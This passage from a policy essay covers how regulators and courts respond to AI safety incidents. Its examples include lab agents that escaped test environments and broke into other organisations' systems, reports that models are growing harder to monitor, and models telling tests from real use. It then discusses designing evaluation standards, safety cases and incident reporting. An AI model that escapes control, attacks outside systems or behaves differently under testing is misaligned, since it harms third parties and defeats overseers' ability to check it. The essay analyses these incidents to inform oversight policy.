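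So far, the Commission has mostly asked developers for information. It first used its new powers in August, when it demanded details from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

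In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers to these requests.

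The Commission may not have power over the tests in which the incidents happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this doubt, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. That exemption, in Article 2, covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use.

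Each reading has some support. The exemption looks strongest for an experimental model that the company never sells, and weaker for a new version of a model already on the market. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers apply only after release, but an agent can attack somebody else's computers months earlier.

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asks the Commission to go beyond evaluating models to removing them from the market and issuing fines. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This would help it catch false reports, but the Commission's experts would have the same immature tests as everyone else.

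### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August. His office then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, instead of SB 53.

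The unfair competition claim is largely about deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. But in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A court can compare those assurances with what happened without deciding how dangerous the models were.

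The nuisance claim requires more judgment from the court. A public nuisance is something that unreasonably harms or endangers a community, such as a factory's fumes. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger the public because its agents could attack almost any computer connected to the internet. A judge would have to decide how serious that danger is and whether it continues. OpenAI can answer that it has since strengthened its safeguards, but the complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing will make that answer harder to accept.

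Bonta probably preferred the older laws because they offer more than a fine of $1 million. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation with no overall limit, and a court can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

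OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and improved its safeguards. The first point is fair, since Anthropic's supposedly closed test environment was also connected to the internet. But it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The investigation also shows how much investigators depend on the company for information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An office that only receives reports will have more trouble getting information than a state with subpoena power.

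No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. There has been more legal action under ordinary law. At least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice.

### Deception and negligence

Deception law can make a voluntary promise binding. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading business practices, has for decades pursued companies that broke their privacy policies, and it could treat safety policies the same way. But the promise has to be specific enough to mislead a reasonable customer. "We take safety seriously" is too vague, but "we test every model in a sealed environment" may be specific enough.

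This creates the same incentive as SB 53 and a worse one to say nothing about safety, since a company that says nothing has made no false statements. SB 53 partly fixes that by requiring large developers to publish something about safety. If what they publish is false, deception law gives the Attorney General a second way to act.

Negligence law applies even to companies that promised nothing. Someone who sues has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused them harm. A court can treat a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves. If most developers cut their cyber tests off from the internet and one doesn't, that developer will find it hard to defend its conduct as reasonable. SB 53 explicitly does not limit claims under other laws.

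Following common industry practice isn't a complete defence. In 1928, two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but in the *T. J. Hooper* case an appeals court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise hold an AI developer liable for skipping a cheap safety test, even if all its competitors skip it too.

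The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later gave a formula for reasonable care. A precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

By this formula, the developer that saved $50 million by not delaying its dangerous model was negligent, because a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage is an expected damage of $100 million. But a court needs evidence for the 1%. If experts' estimates range from 0.01% to 5%, the expected damage is anywhere from $1 million to $500 million, and the court can't use the formula to decide whether the developer was negligent.

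Causation is also hard to prove. A victim of an AI-assisted attack would need to show that the attacker couldn't have done almost as well without the model, and the evidence might be in the developer's private logs. Negligence law therefore suits everyday failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, better than rare catastrophes. It also compensates people only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company before it could pay.

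### Who decides what the words mean?

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when a law uses undefined terms, the companies it regulates decide what compliance means. Laws require accuracy, fairness or human oversight and leave the details to standards that don't exist yet. Each company then writes its own definitions to get its product approved. When somebody sues, the company's documents may be the only detailed account of what the law requires, so the court starts from them.

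When an agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud, no standard limits how many innocent people the system may flag, so the agency or its supplier sets a limit and records its reasons. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and Just Security argues that a published limit on errors could have forced a correction sooner. That is plausible, but an authority that ignored so many complaints might also have ignored a limit.

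American hiring law shows that lawmakers can fill such a gap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discriminatory hiring but doesn't specify how to measure it. Federal guidelines from 1978 provided methods for comparing groups' pass rates and for checking whether a test predicts job performance. But they were written for paper tests, and nobody has produced an equivalent for AI hiring tools.

Just Security proposes judging a rule by whether it lets a regulator measure a company against something other than the company's own choices. SB 53 mostly fails this test because its main requirement is that a company follow a framework it wrote itself, though the law's reporting deadlines and ban on false statements pass. The EU's code of practice does somewhat better because it names four risks that every signatory must assess, but each signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable.

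A court or regulator can later reject a company's definitions, so a developer that chooses a very convenient one takes a legal risk. But judges will find it easier to reject a definition if experts can agree on a better one, and experts often can't agree on the hardest questions in AI safety.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States still has no general federal law on frontier AI safety, and federal officials have often been more interested in limiting the states than in passing one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Governor Hochul signed the act shortly after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at restricting state AI laws.

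On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

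That last condition would be very hard to meet with today's tests. Developers themselves often can't say whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a government lawyer would have to prove that a catastrophe was both possible and close. The condition does protect companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons. Congress could keep that protection and still make the power usable, for instance by letting a court order a short delay while evaluators gather more evidence.

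The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A single national law has advantages, since a developer currently faces a 15-day deadline for incident reports in California and will soon face a 72-hour one in New York. But a national law could also cancel Illinois' audits before the first one takes place.

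The midterm elections may have changed what Congress will accept. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Whatever Congress passes will matter a great deal to the states, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

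## How can a standard be written while the tests are still changing?

Standards bodies can write useful AI safety standards now if they specify how firms run and report tests, put an expiry date on anything that will soon be outdated, and say what a firm must do when results are unclear. They can't yet set a lasting pass mark for safety. New laws in the United States leave most of the detail to companies, so a good standard would be valuable even before stronger laws pass.

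### Too early or too late

One argument for waiting is that AI tests quickly become too easy. The time horizons that METR measures have been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). A test that is hard when drafting starts may be trivial by the time the standard is published. Companies would still run it because the standard required it, and customers would take each pass as a good sign. Companies can also design products to pass a fixed test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less while it was running. AI models can already sometimes tell a test from real use without anyone programming them to. A bad test is also hard to remove, because firms that have paid to pass it will defend it.

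While companies wait for a standard, they keep testing, and they choose their own tests and decide what to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found little consistency in the details that developers' reports give about dangerous-capability tests. Some reports cover only models with their safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Researchers also need comparable reports to learn which tests work, so waiting for better tests before writing a standard may delay those tests. There is also no guarantee that AI will be changing more slowly in five years.

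Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of a standard. A set of test questions can be obsolete within months, while a requirement to record how many attempts the model was given will probably make sense for years.

### Rules for running and reporting tests

STREAM is a checklist for reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, drawn from consultation with 23 experts. The developer states which danger the test relates to and what result would rule the ability in or out. The report includes a sample question, the number of questions and the marking method. It also lists the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the methods testers used to bring out the model's best performance. The developer gives the number of runs and the margin of error, and compares the score with people's scores or explains why that isn't possible. The developer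 also states how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. If a detail would help criminals, the developer shows it to an independent body and publishes that body's statement instead.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also covers how to run a test. The network links government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU. A common mistake is to adjust prompts until a model does well and then report its score on the same questions, to which the prompts are now partly fitted. To prevent this, the guide suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

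With only 100 questions, the guide's percentages leave about 25 for the final score. If the model gets 80% of those right, the margin of error is about ±16 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25)). The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with so few questions should probably keep more for the final run.

Outside testers also need a common way to describe their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels based on testers' access to the model, the information they get about it and the time they have, and matches these levels to the EU code's requirements. A report could then state the tester's level instead of just calling the test independent.

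Developers and testers could adopt all of this at once, and the EU's AI Office could ask for STREAM's three-page template as part of each Model Report. But STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, as McCaslin and colleagues stress, so a company could meet the standard in full while reporting a worthless test.

The guidance is also most developed for the tests that are easiest to automate. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, says consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The network's guide refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to agents, and it leaves out red teams, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, which frontier developers rely on heavily for their most serious decisions. NIST has started to address uplift studies in *Towards Best Practices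 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft published on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February.

### Standards that expire

ISO already publishes provisional documents, called Publicly Available Specifications, which it must convert or withdraw within six years. That is far too long for a list of AI tests. A list might need to expire after six or twelve months, or earlier if the best models pass nearly everything, the questions leak, or an incident occurs that the tests should have predicted.

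Drafters also have to decide what happens when a required test expires. If the requirement disappears, companies gain by letting it lapse, but if it stays in force, they keep running a useless test. It would be better if an expired test no longer counted as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that the company had to apply safeguards until a replacement was ready. Companies would then want a new test quickly, so someone independent would have to make sure it wasn't too easy.

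A standards body could keep the main text of the standard the same while updating the list of accepted tests. Narayanan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from cybersecurity, where standards need small, regular updates as threats change. They also recommend that NIST support testbeds for checking whether AI standards work.

NIST is trying to speed up drafting through "zero drafts". It collects suggestions, publishes a concept paper, writes a full draft and gives it to a standards body, which can still change it. NIST announced the project in March 2025. The first full draft, on documenting models and datasets, came out 16 months later, in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The formal process still hadn't begun. The other draft, on testing, was only an outline at the end of July. NIST says the testing draft will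 offer a general framework rather than focus on specific methods. That should help it last, but companies will still have to choose the tests.

Two other NIST projects differ in who designs the tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. This suits a hospital with an unusual use for AI, but two developers that each designed their own test are hard to compare. Defense One (2026) reports on the other project, a voluntary programme in which NIST supplies common scoring and test data that models haven't seen. NIST could replace the data when it stops being useful without rewriting any rules. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which is very different from testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

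### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

A developer's main claim might be that releasing its model won't give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Suppose tests show that the model answers 10% of dangerous requests and that a separate filter misses 5% of them. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of dangerous requests get a dangerous answer (0.10 × 0.05). If the same cleverly worded requests get past both, the rate could be as high as 5%. The claim therefore depends on whether the failures are independent, and wrongly assuming that they are could understate the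 rate by a factor of ten.

A good safety case states that assumption and says what evidence would disprove it, such as a red team finding that prompts that get past the filter usually get past the model too. The company should agree in advance to reopen its decision if that happens. The company can also replace an outdated test with a better one while keeping the rest of the argument. A standard can therefore require a safety case without naming any test.

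The developer would write the safety case, and a government institute or an auditor would try to break it. The danger is that the developer starts from the conclusion it wants. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard. A regulator could require a second team to write the case against release, though a team employed by the same company might not try very hard. Reviewers of AI safety cases will also need a lot of time, as they do for Anthropic's long Risk Reports.

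### Wider margins for weaker tests

Toxicologists set stricter limits when their evidence is poor. To set a safe dose for people, they often take the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and the other allows for differences in sensitivity between people. If important studies are missing, they may divide by a further factor of up to ten. A manufacturer with poor data therefore gets a lower limit and has a reason to pay for better studies.

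An AI standard could similarly apply its limit to the top of the margin of error instead of to the measured result. Suppose the standard lets a model raise novices' success at a harmless laboratory task by at most 10 percentage points, and about 10% succeed without the model. In a trial with 50 people in each group, chance could hide an effect of almost 10 points at 95% confidence (1.645 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 50) ≈ 0.099), so the developer would pass only if the model made no measured difference. With 200 people in each group, the developer could pass with a measured rise of up to about 4.5 points.

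The EU code already requires a safety margin but lets each company choose the size. The AI Office could instead set a range for companies to choose from. Narayanan and colleagues describe how the Financial Stability Board, an international body, lets the most important banks choose, within fixed limits, the size of one of their buffers against failure.

This method accounts for chance but not for a badly designed trial. If the volunteers are much less determined than a terrorist, a trial with 2,000 of them can measure their performance precisely without showing what a terrorist could do. An extra factor of ten to cover that problem would be a guess. Toxicologists' factors also began as rules of thumb, but toxicologists have had decades of data to check them against.

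### Counting failures after release

A company that monitors its AI in use can count some failures instead of predicting them. Monitoring an agent that handles ten million jobs a month will reveal rare faults that a 300-trial test would miss.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) collects current practice for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers. It suggests monitoring whether a system still works as intended, runs reliably, is clear to its users, resists attacks, follows the rules and benefits society. It reports that methods and even shared terms are still at an early stage. Companies have trouble detecting gradual changes in a system's behaviour and keeping logs across many computers, and they share too little information about incidents.

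Companies can't pool incident data until they agree on what counts as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, proposes defining a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If a criminal tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the result doesn't count, because somebody did instruct it.

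The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes, and to limit network access to an approved list where possible. Such a limit might have kept Anthropic's test agents off the open internet. The agencies say companies should also score the severity of incidents, but they list severity scoring among the areas for future work.

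Incident counts alone could also mislead. If one company reports 12 incidents in 10 million sessions and another reports 3 in 500,000, the second has the higher rate, at 6 per million sessions against 1.2. But it may have searched its logs more carefully. A useful database would therefore need to record the number of sessions and how each company searched its logs, as well as the incidents.

Companies also need some protection if they are to report their own mistakes. American pilots can report theirs to NASA instead of the agency that regulates them, and usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that professional organisations collect anonymised reports on AI risks. No such system covers the whole industry. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists incident sharing as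 future work.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when the first failure could be a catastrophe. It also can't cover models whose weights have been published, and detailed logs can expose users' private conversations.

### What is ready to standardise?

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends that governments and companies:

1. balance common tests with ones adapted to different languages, cultures and uses
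2. test systems throughout their lives
3. train qualified examiners and explain results clearly to different audiences
4. fit tests to each company's role, since a developer and a business that builds on its model need different ones
5. develop tests efficiently, with contributions from around the world

This is sensible advice, but it sets no deadlines and mostly leaves open who should do what. Some steps also conflict, since adapted tests are harder to compare and worldwide consultation takes time.

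Small pilots can show how much adaptation is needed. Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data. In 2025, Singapore also ran an assurance pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. Participants found that deciding what to test was a large part of the work, and that they couldn't count on ready-made test data to fit their applications. These findings support the fourth step and suggest that a standard for ordinary businesses should specify how to choose tests rather than name one test for everybody.

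Some practices for AI agents are much more mature than others. "Least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task, is the closest to a settled rule. Authorities in Singapore, China and the United States all recommend it, and several leading developers already run agents in isolated environments. A standard could require least privilege today, and an auditor could check an agent's permissions. Traceable identities, which show which agent did what and on whose behalf, are also becoming common in cloud services.

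Preventing failures that spread among many agents is still a research problem, as is securing the outside tools and components that agents depend on. A standard could call for companies to record such failures but couldn't yet prescribe a proven remedy.

### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a draft standard says that "the model shall be adequately tested for dangerous capabilities". A developer could spend an afternoon or a year on testing and claim to have complied. For biological weapons, the drafters could write this instead:

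> Before releasing a model, the developer must compare how well the model and biology students using a search engine answer practical questions about biological weapons. Specialists must first spend at least ten working days trying to bring out the model's best performance with its safeguards off. The developer must then test it on at least 100 questions that nobody used in that work, and give an independent reviewer the full record. The developer must apply the safeguards in Annex A unless the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's score is below the students' score. The result lapses after six months, or earlier under Annex B.

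The numbers are only examples, but a frontier developer could meet all of these requirements today.

| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it | When it lapses early (Annex B) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with students | A dated plan, written before the test, and the students' results | Experts identify an important danger that the questions miss |
| Bring out its best performance | A log of the prompts, tools and settings tried, with the score for each | A new method or tool raises the score substantially |
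| Use unseen questions | The exact model version, all answers, the number of runs and the margin of error | The questions leak, or the developer changes the model |
| Let an outsider check | A statement of what the reviewer saw and what the developer refused to show | The reviewer learns that the record was incomplete |
| Apply safeguards if the result is unclear | A signed decision, including any disagreement among staff | A safeguard fails or stops covering some users |

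Suppose the students score 30% and the model scores 24% on 100 questions. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the model's true score could be as high as 32%, and the developer has to apply the safeguards. If the model gets the same score on 400 questions, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and its true score could be as high as 28%, so the developer may release it without the safeguards. This example leaves out the uncertainty in the students' own score. The developer can comply in either case, because the clause specifies what to do when the evidence is weak.

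Today's best models would almost certainly beat the students, so the clause would require safeguards for them. Its main use would be to identify weaker models that don't need safeguards. Annex A would then be harder to draft than the clause. It could require filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, a bug bounty programme and a deadline for fixing reported flaws. The reviewer could confirm that these measures were in place, but not that they would stop a determined attacker.
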